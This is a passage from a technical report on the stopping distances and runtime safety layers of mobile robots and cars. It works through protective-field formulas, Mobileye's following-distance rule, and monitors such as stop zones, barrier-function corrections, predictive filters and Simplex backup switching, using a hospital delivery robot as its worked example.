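| ZF | Feet, if the robot sits low over the floor | 150 mm | 150 mm |
| ZB | Loss of braking force, here 10% of the braking distance | 113 mm | 28 mm |
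| SL | Length of the field | 1,758 mm | 694 mm |

The field is about 1.76 metres long at full speed and 0.69 metres at half speed. It shrinks by more than half because most of it is braking distance, which falls to a quarter when speed halves. The whole field doesn't shrink that much because the reaction distance only halves and three of the supplements don't depend on speed.

ZR is zero here only if there is no retroreflector less than a metre beyond the edge of the field. Retroreflectors send light straight back to its source and can dazzle the scanner, so SICK requires another 200 mm when one is that close. A strip of reflective tape on a corridor wall could therefore lengthen the field by more than a tenth.

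ZF allows for a person's toes, which extend closer to the robot than the part of the leg the scanner detects. A robot with less than 120 mm of clearance underneath can injure them, so SICK adds a flat 150 mm, which engineers can sometimes reduce. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a page from the Danish mobile robot maker MiR, warns that MiR's protective fields do not account for feet and tells sites to have staff wear safety shoes. That may work in a factory, but a hospital can't require its patients to wear them.

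A scanner measures each distance with some error, so without a supplement to the field, it may fail to detect a person in time in a strip along the field's edge. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a summary of a study by the German accident insurers' research institute, reports that users often ignored the manufacturers' instructions for supplements or poorly understood how scanners work, but it gives no figures for how often.

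### People who walk towards the robot

SICK's formula for vehicles includes the robot's speed but not the person's because, according to the manual, the formula assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still.

Now suppose someone walks towards the hospital robot while looking at a phone. The robot needs 0.18 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to brake. In those 1.68 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.7 metres. The field would have to grow from 1.76 to about 4.45 metres for the robot to stop before they meet.

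With the shorter field, the robot and the person would collide about 0.6 seconds after the person crossed the field's edge, while the robot was still moving at about 1.1 m/s. SICK's formula therefore guarantees passive safety only if people stop.

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning protective devices. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), its current edition, added a calculation for mobile machines when nobody knows which direction a person will come from. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment company, gives the formula:

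S = K × T + DDS + SM + Z

K is the person's speed and T is the total time until the machine stops. DDS is how far a part of the body can reach past the protective device before the device reacts. SM is how far the machine moves during T, and Z is extra distance to allow for factors such as measurement error. For the hospital robot, K × T is the 2.7 metres above, and SM is the same 1.40 metres as before if the robot doesn't speed up while reacting.

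Even this formula does not cover everyone, because the standard applies to walking but not to running, jumping or falling, and only to people aged 14 and over. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the previous edition, warned that children might move more quickly and that a sensor might detect them later, and it noted that its data came from industrial experience. A nurse running to an emergency at 4 m/s would cover 6.7 metres while the robot stopped.

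The hospital also cannot simply adopt the rules for factory vehicles, because a corridor with visitors in it counts as a public zone. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks, does not cover the additional hazards of public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness.

If the designer assumes that a person will keep walking towards the robot, the robot needs either a lower speed or a longer protective field. With its existing 1.76-metre field, it has to slow to about 0.58 m/s to stop in time. If it keeps its speed, the field must extend 4.45 metres ahead, and almost everyone coming the other way will trigger it.

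*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off around fixed robot arms, using a formula that also accounts for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A large field allows the arm to move fast, but people who are only passing by keep entering it. A small field causes fewer stops but forces the arm to move more slowly, unless it can brake harder. The most productive size depends on how many people pass by, so the researchers recorded workers' movements with a camera over several shifts. They replayed the recordings against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and recommended the field that lost the least time.

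In one working factory cell, the method shortened the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells, but this is a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data from publication. The approach is still attractive for a hospital because the recordings affect only which of several safe fields the engineers choose, so a mistake in the camera software can waste time but can't make the field unsafe.

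In a hospital, the cautious assumption is worth the lower speed wherever patients walk. Patients may be confused, unwell or unable to get out of the way, so SICK's assumption that people will notice the robot and stand still is least plausible for them. The robot can drive faster in service corridors that only trained staff use.

### Why a robot may not fit through a door

The field must also be wider than the robot. SICK's formula adds the general, reflection and foot supplements to the robot's width on each side. For a robot 0.70 metres wide, the field is 0.70 + 2 × (0.10 + 0.15) = 1.20 metres wide. The robot would fit through a 1.0-metre doorway with 15 cm of clearance on each side, but it stops because the door frame is inside the field.

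Slowing down doesn't make the field narrower, because speed does not appear in the width formula. Removing the foot supplement would reduce the width to 0.90 metres, which would just fit, but the designers would then need another way to protect people's feet.

Real robots have the same difficulty. MiR (2021) gives a minimum doorway width of 1.3 metres for the MiR250, which is about 0.6 metres wide, when it uses its default protective fields. If the site mutes the fields, so that objects in them no longer trigger a stop, 0.80 metres is enough. For corridors, MiR (2024) gives 1.45 metres with default fields and 0.90 metres with muted ones.

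Muting the protective fields lets the robot through the door, but it removes protection where people are likely to appear suddenly, so the robot has to move slowly to make up for some of the loss. MiR's *Overspeed detection* describes a function that halts a robot with muted fields if it exceeds 0.3 m/s. The hospital robot could stop within 10 cm at that speed, but it would still need something to trigger the stop.

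### Changing the field with speed

A robot that used its full-speed field even when moving slowly would stop for people it could easily avoid hitting. Manufacturers therefore store several fields in the robot, which switches between them according to its speed. MiR's fields also bend in the direction of a turn and grow when the robot carries a load.

Each field must be long enough for the highest speed at which the robot uses it. Suppose the hospital robot has one field for speeds up to 0.75 m/s and another for speeds above that, up to 1.5 m/s. At 0.8 m/s it needs a field of about 0.75 metres but uses the full 1.76. Adding more fields reduces this excess but requires more switching and more configurations to test.

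Switching fields too late can leave the robot unable to stop in time. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.75 m/s and a patient is standing 1.2 metres ahead, outside the short field. If the robot accelerates to 1.5 m/s and only then switches to the long field, it detects the patient and brakes at once, but it needs 1.40 metres to stop, which is more than the distance left. The safety layer must therefore switch to the long field before the robot speeds up, and return to the short one only after it has slowed down. SICK warns about this case and requires engineers to time each switch so that the scanner detects a person far enough away. If they can't fix the timing exactly, the fields have to overlap.

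A wrong speed reading is just as dangerous, because the robot may then use a short field while moving fast. SICK calls for two independent encoders, which measure how fast the wheels turn, to guard against one breaking. But if the wheels lock and skid on a wet floor, both encoders will show a speed lower than the robot's actual speed.

A robot can calculate a field continuously instead of storing a few. The learned navigation system in *G2-Nav* (2026) has a "reflex zone", which covers the path the robot would travel in the next 1.5 seconds at its current speed and turning rate. The zone is 0.8 metres wide and curves when the robot turns. The system treats lidar points inside the zone as immediate threats unless it has otherwise accounted for them.

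The length of this zone is proportional to speed, but braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so the two cannot match at every speed. With the hospital robot's brakes and supplements, a 1.5-second zone would be too short below about 0.2 m/s, where the fixed supplements matter most, and again above about 2.2 m/s. Between those speeds it would be too long. At full speed, for example, it would be 2.25 metres when 1.76 metres would be enough. A rule based on a fixed time is easy to explain and program, but a designer has to check it against the stopping distance at every speed the robot can reach.

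Even a well-fitted protective field slows the work down. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot arm had a protective sphere around each of its links, and the software recalculated each sphere's size every tenth of a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. The arm was at a workstation, so this figure is only a rough guide to the slowdown for a robot in a corridor.

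### Following distance on the road

Cars would keep very large gaps if they calculated their fields as robots do, treating whatever is ahead as stationary. A car ahead is usually moving and needs some distance to stop too. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, accounts for that distance.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider two cars in one lane. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it might. The follower doesn't respond at first and may even be accelerating. Then it brakes, perhaps less hard than the leader, until both cars are at rest. A gap is safe if the cars don't touch in this case. The smallest safe gap is

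d = vρ + ½cρ² + (v + cρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed and u the leader's, ρ is the follower's response time, and c is its greatest acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at b or harder, and the leader brakes at no more than B.

The formula is the same as for stopping distance, except that it allows for the follower gaining speed before it brakes and subtracts the leader's braking distance.

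Take two cars at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s² during it. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8, the gap is

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres.

If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to 9.7 metres, and if both brake at 4 m/s², it is still only 11.6 metres. The earlier, larger gap therefore comes mainly from assuming that the leader can stop in half the distance the follower needs, not from weak brakes.

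With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed could carry about 3,800 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 1,800 at the longer one. But the shorter gap is safe only if the follower brakes at 8 m/s² every time, whatever the condition of its tyres and the road.

When the gap becomes too small, the follower must start braking after its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It often doesn't need to stop completely. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* describes the same response for its cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Like the proof for the stoppable robot, theirs shows that each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and that braking ends it without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved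 the rule for driving in one lane with KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for robots.

The derivation of the original formula requires the leader to brake at least as hard as the follower, so that the cars are closest when both have stopped. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that the model does not cover a follower with better brakes than the car ahead. Suppose that in the example above the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader, perhaps a loaded lorry, at no more than 4 m/s². The formula then gives a gap of zero, but the follower gains almost 1.9 metres on the lorry before its stronger brakes take effect, so it would hit the lorry if it started any closer than that. The error is small, but it makes the gap too short, so engineers who copy the formula into a safety layer need to handle this case separately.

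### Which assumptions cost the most

The table starts from the 1.76-metre field and the 25.7-metre gap, then changes one assumption at a time to show the effect of each.

| Machine | Assumption changed | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot at 1.5 m/s | None | 1.76 m |
| | There is a reflector near the field | 1.96 m |
| | Reaction takes twice as long | 2.03 m |
| | Brakes are half as strong | 3.00 m |
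| | The person walks towards the robot | 4.45 m |
| Car at 15 m/s | None | 25.7 m |
| | The follower does not accelerate while reacting | 21.6 m |
| | Reaction takes twice as long | 38.1 m |
| | The leader stops instantly | 39.8 m |
| | The leader brakes no harder than the follower | 11.6 m |

Allowing for the walking person more than doubles the robot's original field. The car's gap ranges from 11.6 to 39.8 metres, depending on what we assume about the leader's braking. Reaction time affects the car's distance much more than the robot's, because the car travels ten times as far in each second of delay.

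Engineers can measure their own machine's brakes and reaction time and pay for better ones, but they can't do this for pedestrians or the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a follower can't know exactly how hard the leader can brake. Setting B, the assumed limit on the leader's braking, very high covers more cases but leads to extremely defensive driving. If B is infinite, the follower treats every car ahead as if it were stationary. They argue that regulators should set these values because they determine what each driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

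That division of work is reasonable. The formula is simple physics and doesn't need a public decision. The public should decide how much risk to accept from a car that brakes unusually hard in exchange for a road that carries twice the traffic, and a manufacturer has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Wet floors, loads, slopes and blind corners

All these calculations use a fixed braking rate, but a machine's real braking rate varies from place to place. If the hospital robot crosses a freshly mopped floor and can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.52 metres to stop, even without supplements. It would hit an object at the edge of its 1.76-metre field at almost 0.9 m/s, although the scanner worked perfectly and the monitor braked on time.

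On a 5% downhill slope, gravity pulls the robot forward at about 0.49 m/s². If the brakes can slow the robot by at most 1.0 m/s² on level ground, only 0.51 m/s² remains on the slope, and the braking distance from 1.5 m/s nearly doubles to 2.2 metres. From 0.5 m/s, it grows by only 12 cm. This helps explain why MiR's data sheet limits the MiR250 to slopes of 5%, at 0.5 m/s.

A load makes the robot heavier, so the same braking force slows it less. If the brakes limit the braking force, a 100 kg robot's braking distance grows by half when it carries 50 kg of linen. The robot also needs more room to stop if the load's centre of gravity is behind the drive wheels, according to *Test braking distance*, MiR's guide for the people who install its robots. A load that is hard to turn makes the robot swing further when it brakes while pivoting, so the field has to be wider as well as longer.

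MiR therefore requires an on-site test with the production hardware. Installers drive the robot at a cardboard box or similar object, 60 cm wide and 20 cm high, roughly the cross-section of a person lying on the floor. They do this five times at each speed, with the heaviest load and the lightest, and on the steepest slope the robot will use. MiR suggests that the robot stop at least 215 mm from the object, or 65 mm if staff wear safety shoes. The 150 mm difference equals SICK's supplement for feet.

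Each of the five runs gives a measured stopping distance, so the installers can learn more about rare failures than they could from five passes or fails. If all five stops end within a centimetre of each other and 20 cm clear of the limit, the installers have good evidence about braking on that floor on that day, but no evidence about the same floor when wet unless they also test it wet. For cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different braking values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car then has to recognise which surface it is on. A hospital can more easily assume the worst floor everywhere, or keep the robot away while the cleaners are working.

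If the robot fails a test, installers can lower its speed, change its load or lengthen the field. According to MiR, lengthening the field requires a new certification of the robot, as does any other change to the scanner configuration.

A longer field doesn't help at a blind corner, because the scanner can't detect anyone behind the wall. The robot has to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can observe. Suppose a person could step out one metre ahead of the hospital robot. If the person then stands still, the robot may approach the corner at up to about 1.0 m/s. If the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the limit is about 0.24 m/s, less than a sixth of the robot's normal speed.

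The robot can gain some of this back by keeping away from the inside wall, which lets the scanner detect people sooner. RSS also includes a rule that cars must be careful where visibility is limited. But a monitor that checks only whether the protective field is empty will let the robot approach the corner at full speed. Designers therefore need a separate speed limit for such places, either marked on the robot's map or calculated from how far its sensors can see.

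## Choosing between stopping, slowing, correcting and handing over

When a monitor detects a hazard, it can stop the robot, slow it down, change the policy's command just enough to make it safe, or temporarily hand control to another controller. The gentler options preserve more of the robot's progress, but the safety layer needs more information about the robot and its surroundings to use them.

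Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s when a trolley rolls out of a doorway and stops 0.9 metres ahead. The robot can brake at 1.0 m/s², and its designers want it to keep a buffer of 0.3 metres from any obstacle. The policy has not responded to the trolley and commands another 1.2 m/s. Three simple rules would replace that command with very different speeds:

| Rule | Calculation | Speed allowed |
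|---|---|---|
| Stop zone, 1.0 m long | The trolley is inside the zone | 0 m/s |
| Slowdown zone, 30% | 0.3 × 1.2 | 0.36 m/s |
| Speed cap based on braking | √(2 × 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.3)) | 1.10 m/s |

The speed cap is the highest speed from which the robot could brake to rest at the edge of the buffer.

The robot can't reach any of these speeds instantly. It needs 0.72 metres to stop from 1.2 m/s, so even if it brakes immediately, it stops 0.18 metres from the trolley, inside the buffer. With the 0.18-second reaction time from the previous section, it would hit the trolley at about 0.27 m/s. Because the trolley appears so late, all three rules begin with hard braking.

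They differ more if the robot arrives at 0.8 m/s. The stop zone still halts it and the slowdown zone cuts its speed to 0.24 m/s, but the cap has no effect until the trolley is 0.62 metres away.

### Stop and slowdown zones

A zone is an area around the robot, like the protective field in the previous section. The monitor uses only the sensor's distance readings. In each cycle it counts the readings that fall inside the zone, and if there are enough, it reduces the policy's command in a fixed way.

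Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, includes a Collision Monitor that works like this. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* defines four modes:

| Mode | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Enough points in the zone | The robot halts until the obstacle has gone |
| Slowdown | Enough points in the zone | The robot drives at a fixed fraction of its speed |
| Limit | Enough points in the zone | Fixed maximums apply to forward speed and turning rate |
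| Approach | Estimated time to collision is too short | The robot slows until that time is long enough again |

If several zones trigger at once, the strictest one applies.

A stop zone prevents collisions with stationary obstacles if it is longer than the stopping distance plus the buffer and the sensor detects the obstacle as soon as it enters the zone. A slowdown zone alone does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision. In the example, the robot slows to 0.36 m/s about 25 cm from the trolley and hits it less than a second later.

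A slowdown zone and a stop zone work better together. At 0.36 m/s the robot needs a stop zone of only 0.36 metres, including the buffer. If the slowdown zone begins at 1.02 metres, the robot has room to slow to that speed before the trolley enters the stop zone. It can then creep forward in places where a single long stop zone would keep it stopped.

The time before collision that the approach mode maintains has to suit the robot's brakes. At 1.2 m/s the robot is 0.75 seconds from the trolley. If the required time is 2 seconds, it has to slow to 0.45 m/s and keep slowing as it gets closer. If it is 0.5 seconds, the robot doesn't slow until the trolley is 0.6 metres away, which is too late to stop. Keeping the time constant means braking at a rate equal to the speed divided by that time, so this robot's brakes require a setting of at least 1.2 seconds, longer than the 0.5 seconds that Nav2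 lists among its example values.

Copying settings from a demonstration is risky for the same reason. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, a tutorial with a small simulated robot, uses a stop zone and a slowdown zone that reach 0.4 and 0.6 metres ahead, respectively. With those zones, the hospital robot would hit the trolley at about 0.5 m/s.

The tutorial's zones also trigger only when at least four points fall inside them. This keeps a single stray reading from stopping the robot, but it can make the zones miss thin objects. A scanner that takes 360 readings per turn spaces them about 1.6 cm apart at 0.9 metres, so a drip-stand pole 2.5 cm thick returns only one or two. The pole won't return four until it is less than half a metre away, which is too close for a robot moving at 1.2 m/s to stop in time.

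More often, though, zones fail by intervening unnecessarily. Suppose a trolley is parked against the wall and stays just inside the edge of the zone while the robot drives 3 metres past it. The robot's path misses the trolley, but the monitor doesn't account for that. At full speed the pass takes 2.5 seconds. With the slowdown zone it takes more than 8, and with the stop zone the robot never gets past.

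Zones remain popular partly because they take little computation to check. The Nav2 project reports that checking a 360-point scan against a stop zone takes about 4.5 milliseconds, and that the approach mode takes up to 21 milliseconds on a 24,000-point cloud.

### Correcting a command to the nearest permitted one

Instead of applying a fixed reduction, the safety layer can search for the permitted command that is closest to the policy's. Hobbs and colleagues write this as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

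choose u to minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to aᵢ·u + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every obstacle i

Here u is the command, which must also be within the limits of the motors and brakes. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the robot's current state and the obstacle's position. If the policy's own command satisfies every inequality, it goes through unchanged.

The inequalities come from a control barrier function, a quantity h that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, a suitable choice is

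h = 2b(d − s) − v²

where d is the gap, s the buffer, v the speed and b the maximum braking. This is the rule from the first section that the robot must be able to stop in time, with a buffer added. The barrier condition limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

A large margin may shrink quickly. When h reaches zero it may not shrink at all, so the robot can't cross the boundary. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −2v(b + u). Substituting this gives a limit on the acceleration:

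u ≤ −b + αh/(2v)

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s when the trolley is 0.9 metres ahead. Then h is 0.2, and with α set to 5 per second, u can be at most −0.5 m/s². If the policy commands a constant speed, the safety layer makes the robot brake at 0.5 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 0.7 m/s², the safety layer leaves its command unchanged.

The designer chooses α, which determines how early the correction begins. For a robot travelling at a steady 1.0 m/s, the correction begins 1.8 metres from the trolley when α is 1 per second, and 0.9 metres away when α is 10 per second. Full braking would be enough from 0.8 metres. A larger α therefore makes the correction later and more abrupt.

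Hobbs and colleagues compare correction with switching in a simulation where the main controller always accelerates towards a wall, starting from rest 1.75 metres away. The switch allows full acceleration until the last safe moment and then applies full braking. The correction begins a little sooner and reduces the acceleration gradually. They point out that abrupt switching can wear out motors and be unpleasant for passengers. It could also spill whatever a hospital robot is carrying.

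In two dimensions, the nearest permitted command may be a slight turn instead of braking. The parked trolley beside the robot's path would then cause little or no delay.

The guarantee holds only if satisfying the inequalities keeps the robot in the safe set and every state in that set has an available command that satisfies them. In the example, full braking always satisfies them because it makes dh/dt zero. With several obstacles or a complicated robot, the hard part is finding a function that meets both conditions.

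The function h has to include speed as well as distance. If h were only the gap, the inequality would not contain u, because changing the acceleration doesn't immediately change how fast the gap is shrinking. The program would then have nothing to adjust.

Engineers can also fit the barrier function to data. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to do this, using about ten minutes of driving per robot type and half an hour of recordings of two pedestrians. Their method skips the quadratic program. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s evaluates 28 combinations of forward speed and turning rate by predicting where each would take it. It discards those the networks rate as unsafe, then picks the best of the rest for reaching its goal.

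The predictions also account for the delay between a command and its effect. The software simulates the commands it has already sent, then plans from where the robot will be when a new command takes effect. The simple formula above leaves out this delay, so its results are too optimistic for real machines.

A learned barrier function has a weaker guarantee than one proven to satisfy the barrier condition in every safe state. Training only penalises violations on the recorded data, so violations may still occur elsewhere. Using a learned barrier function adds a second learned component whose rare errors are hard to rule out.

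### Accepting a command only if a safe continuation exists

A predictive filter checks whether the robot would still have a safe way out after following the policy's command. Reinforcement learning researchers often call this kind of safety layer a shield, especially when it also runs during training. Pek and Althoff's emergency paths for cars, described earlier, rely on the same principle.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, set out a general version. The filter always has a safe plan in storage, and each cycle runs as follows:

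1. The policy proposes a command.
2. A planner extends it into a sequence that starts with that command and ends in a state the robot can hold indefinitely, such as standing still.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If every state along the way is safe, the sequence replaces the stored plan.
4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, whether that plan is new or old.

If the stored plan is safe at the start and the checker never accepts an unsafe one, the robot stays safe. The proof goes step by step, like the one for the stoppable robot. Nobody has to verify the planner, which can even be another neural network, because an unsafe plan fails the check. If the check takes too long, the robot continues with the plan it already has.

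A checker that rejected everything would also achieve safety, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result about progress. They show that the policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners and checkers don't fully meet these conditions, and each failure causes unnecessary interventions.

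The filter was tested on simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks, including a case with 15 aircraft crossing a circle. The networks alone caused a collision. With the filter, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

Suppose each of the hospital robot's cycles lasts 0.1 seconds. If the robot continued at 1.2 m/s for one cycle and then braked, it would travel 0.84 metres and stop 6 cm from the trolley. That is inside the buffer, so the filter rejects the command. If the corridor is wide enough, a planner could propose steering around the trolley instead, and the robot would lose very little time.

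When a predictive filter rejects a new plan, the robot follows its stored plan and brakes. If a trolley has just come out of a doorway, however, the stored plan passed its check before the trolley appeared, and the safety proof covers only disturbances included in the model. To cover such trolleys, the model would have to include a possible one at every doorway the robot passes, and the robot would drive more slowly along the whole corridor. Predictive filters typically fail because the model leaves something out or because it includes so much that few plans pass.

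### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture from the first section, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller. When that backup only brakes, Simplex closely resembles a predictive filter. A more capable backup can keep driving, for example by following the corridor at a walking pace.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check this. Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, so the monitor only has to test whether the robot's next state lies inside it. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the next state at run time to see whether it reaches a known safe state without violating a rule.

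The advance calculation leaves little work for the robot's computer, but it becomes impractical for complicated machines and may need repeating whenever the robot or its surroundings change. Run-time simulation handles change better, though its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go.

The hospital robot's recoverable region, with braking as the backup, is the set of states where the margin h is zero or greater. At 1.2 m/s, the monitor would have had to switch to braking 1.02 metres from the trolley, but in this example there was no trolley to detect at that point.

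### A delivery robot that follows a path

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, calculated a recoverable region in advance for a robot that delivers parcels on pavements about 2 metres wide. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The main controller is a learned policy that drives at up to 1 m/s. The backup uses pure pursuit, a simple method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path, and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

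To find the region from which the backup could recover, the researchers simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. The starting states varied in distance from the path, heading and position along it. A run counted as a recovery if the robot came within 10 cm of the path and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds. Within the resulting region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The researchers subtracted 5 cm, the distance the robot can travel in one control period, and set the system to switch to the backup when the deviation exceeds 0.631 metres. A large enough angle between the robot and the path also triggers the switch.

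They then ran each controller 30 times in simulation on a 70-metre course with sharp corners. They also made a deliberately bad policy by ending its training early.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Badly trained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
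| Badly trained policy with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Simplex kept both policies within the 1-metre limit, which both exceeded on their own. But the learned policy contributed almost nothing on this course, since the combined system was hardly faster than its backup alone and strayed further from the path. Regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller that adapts its speed, also met the limit and drove nearly twice as fast.

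The main reason is probably how long the backup stays in charge. After each switch, the monitor waits 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations, before returning control to the policy. The robot covers about 6 metres in that time and the straight sections are 7.5 to 10 metres long, so one switch at each corner is enough to keep the backup driving most of the way round.

On a smoothly curved track, where the backup rarely had to take over from the fully trained policy, the combined system averaged 0.543 m/s, compared with 0.498 m/s for the backup alone. Switching slows the system little when the policy is good enough that switches are rare.

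The results also show a gap in the guarantee. The badly trained policy took the robot 0.936 metres from its path, although more than a million simulations had predicted no more than 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp street corners, which created worse cases than any in the analysis. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit because the limit left a margin above the predicted maximum.

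### Small racing cars that look one second ahead

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, checked safety at run time on one-tenth-scale cars. They used reachability analysis, which calculates every position a vehicle could occupy over some period, given uncertainty about its state and behaviour.

Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the main controller's command and calculates a chain of boxes that together contain every position the car could reach if it held that command for one second. The monitor does the same for the other cars, assuming they keep their current speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap with a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the monitor switches to the backup.

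The boxes are larger than necessary, so some overlaps are false alarms. The software therefore repeats the calculation, halving the step length each time to tighten the boxes, until it has used its 25 milliseconds. On the car's own computer, the calculation overran this limit less than 2% of the time on average, although the team did not use an operating system with guaranteed timing.

Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers in simulated races with two or three cars, at three speeds, with and without obstacles. Each of the 12 combinations had five one-minute runs. The totals below add up their results:

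| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera-based neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Switching helped the neural network a great deal, even though nobody had analysed how the network worked. But it made the gap follower perform worse. The gap follower steers towards the widest opening and was already good at avoiding collisions. In two-car races at 0.5 m/s, it collided in none of ten runs by itself and in all ten with the safety layer.

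The paper doesn't explain this reversal. One possible cause is that the backup drives at no more than 0.3 m/s while the other cars travel at 0.5 m/s, so the car becomes a slow obstacle whenever it switches to the backup. But the three-car races at the same speed had no collisions, so the speed difference alone can't explain the reversal.

The backup is a cautious gap follower, which the team did not verify. The monitor checks whether holding the main controller's command would cause a collision within a second. It doesn't check whether the backup could still avoid one afterwards, which the Simplex guarantee requires. The calculation of the boxes is mathematically sound, but this doesn't make the whole system safe.

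In later tests, the researchers eliminated all collisions by looking further ahead. The backup then had to drive much more of the time.

### Why finer interventions need better models

A gentle intervention leaves the robot moving closer to its limits, so errors in the model matter more. On the wet floor from the previous section, the hospital robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s². A robot following the speed cap is travelling at 1.10 m/s when the trolley is 0.9 metres ahead. It needs 1.2 metres to stop, so it hits the trolley at about 0.55 m/s. Under the crude rule, which wastes time on a dry floor, the robot has already slowed to 0.36 m/s and needs only 13 cm to stop.

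Designers can allow for uncertainty, but fine-grained intervention then loses some of its advantage. Musau and colleagues measured this by widening the monitor's range of values for the car's acceleration and motor. The neural network drove the car 80% of the time with no uncertainty and 45% of the time with 30% uncertainty.

The effect was stronger when the car had to estimate its own position. At 45% uncertainty, the network drove 38% of the time when the monitor had the car's exact position, but less than 2% when it had only an estimate. That was arguably too little to justify the computing power needed to run the network.

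A correction or a predictive filter therefore makes sense only if engineers can measure the brakes, delays and sensor errors well enough to keep the margins small. This might be possible in a hospital with dry floors, fixed loads and good scanners. If the robot carries different loads throughout the day, a pair of zones may lose less time, because a finer method would need margins large enough to remove most of its benefit.

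### When no permitted command exists

In the original example, the trolley appears when the robot is already moving too fast to stop outside the buffer. The margin h is −0.24, and with α at 1 per second the barrier condition requires braking at 1.1 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 1.0 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. It can also have no solution when one obstacle requires a left turn and another requires a right turn.

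The software must have a command ready, because the motors will do something in the next cycle regardless. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this situation. For the hospital robot, the obvious choice is full braking, which stops it 0.18 metres from the trolley. This breaks the robot's buffer rule but avoids a collision. If a collision is unavoidable, some methods look for the command that does the least damage, which requires a way to compare injuries with broken equipment. Few indoor robots need such a comparison, because braking also makes most impacts milder.

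*Adaptive Reinforcement and Model Predictive Control Switching for Safe Human-Robot Cooperative Navigation* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a person through clutter. A learned switch blends a cautious command from a quadratic program with the command from a learned policy. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot uses only the learned policy's command.

They argue that the program often fails in narrow gaps because its simplified description of the obstacles leaves no room, even though a real path exists. A robot that stopped at every such failure would get stuck. In their hardest simulated setting, the combined system completed 82.5% of 300 trials and the policy alone completed 79.4%. A conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead completed 24.1%, compared with 98.4% in an empty corridor.

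These figures don't justify handing control back to the policy. The advantage over the policy alone is about as large as you would expect from chance in 300 trials. The task also counts a trial as failed if the robot falls more than 2.5 metres behind the person for one second, so a robot that stops safely scores no better than one that crashes. Liu and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

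Their program may also fail more often than necessary. It checks clearance only one 0.05-second step ahead, so at 1 m/s it starts restricting the robot when an obstacle is 5 cm from the minimum clearance, although the robot needs 50 cm to brake. By then, no command the robot can carry out will satisfy the condition. Checking far enough ahead to cover the braking distance would prevent this.

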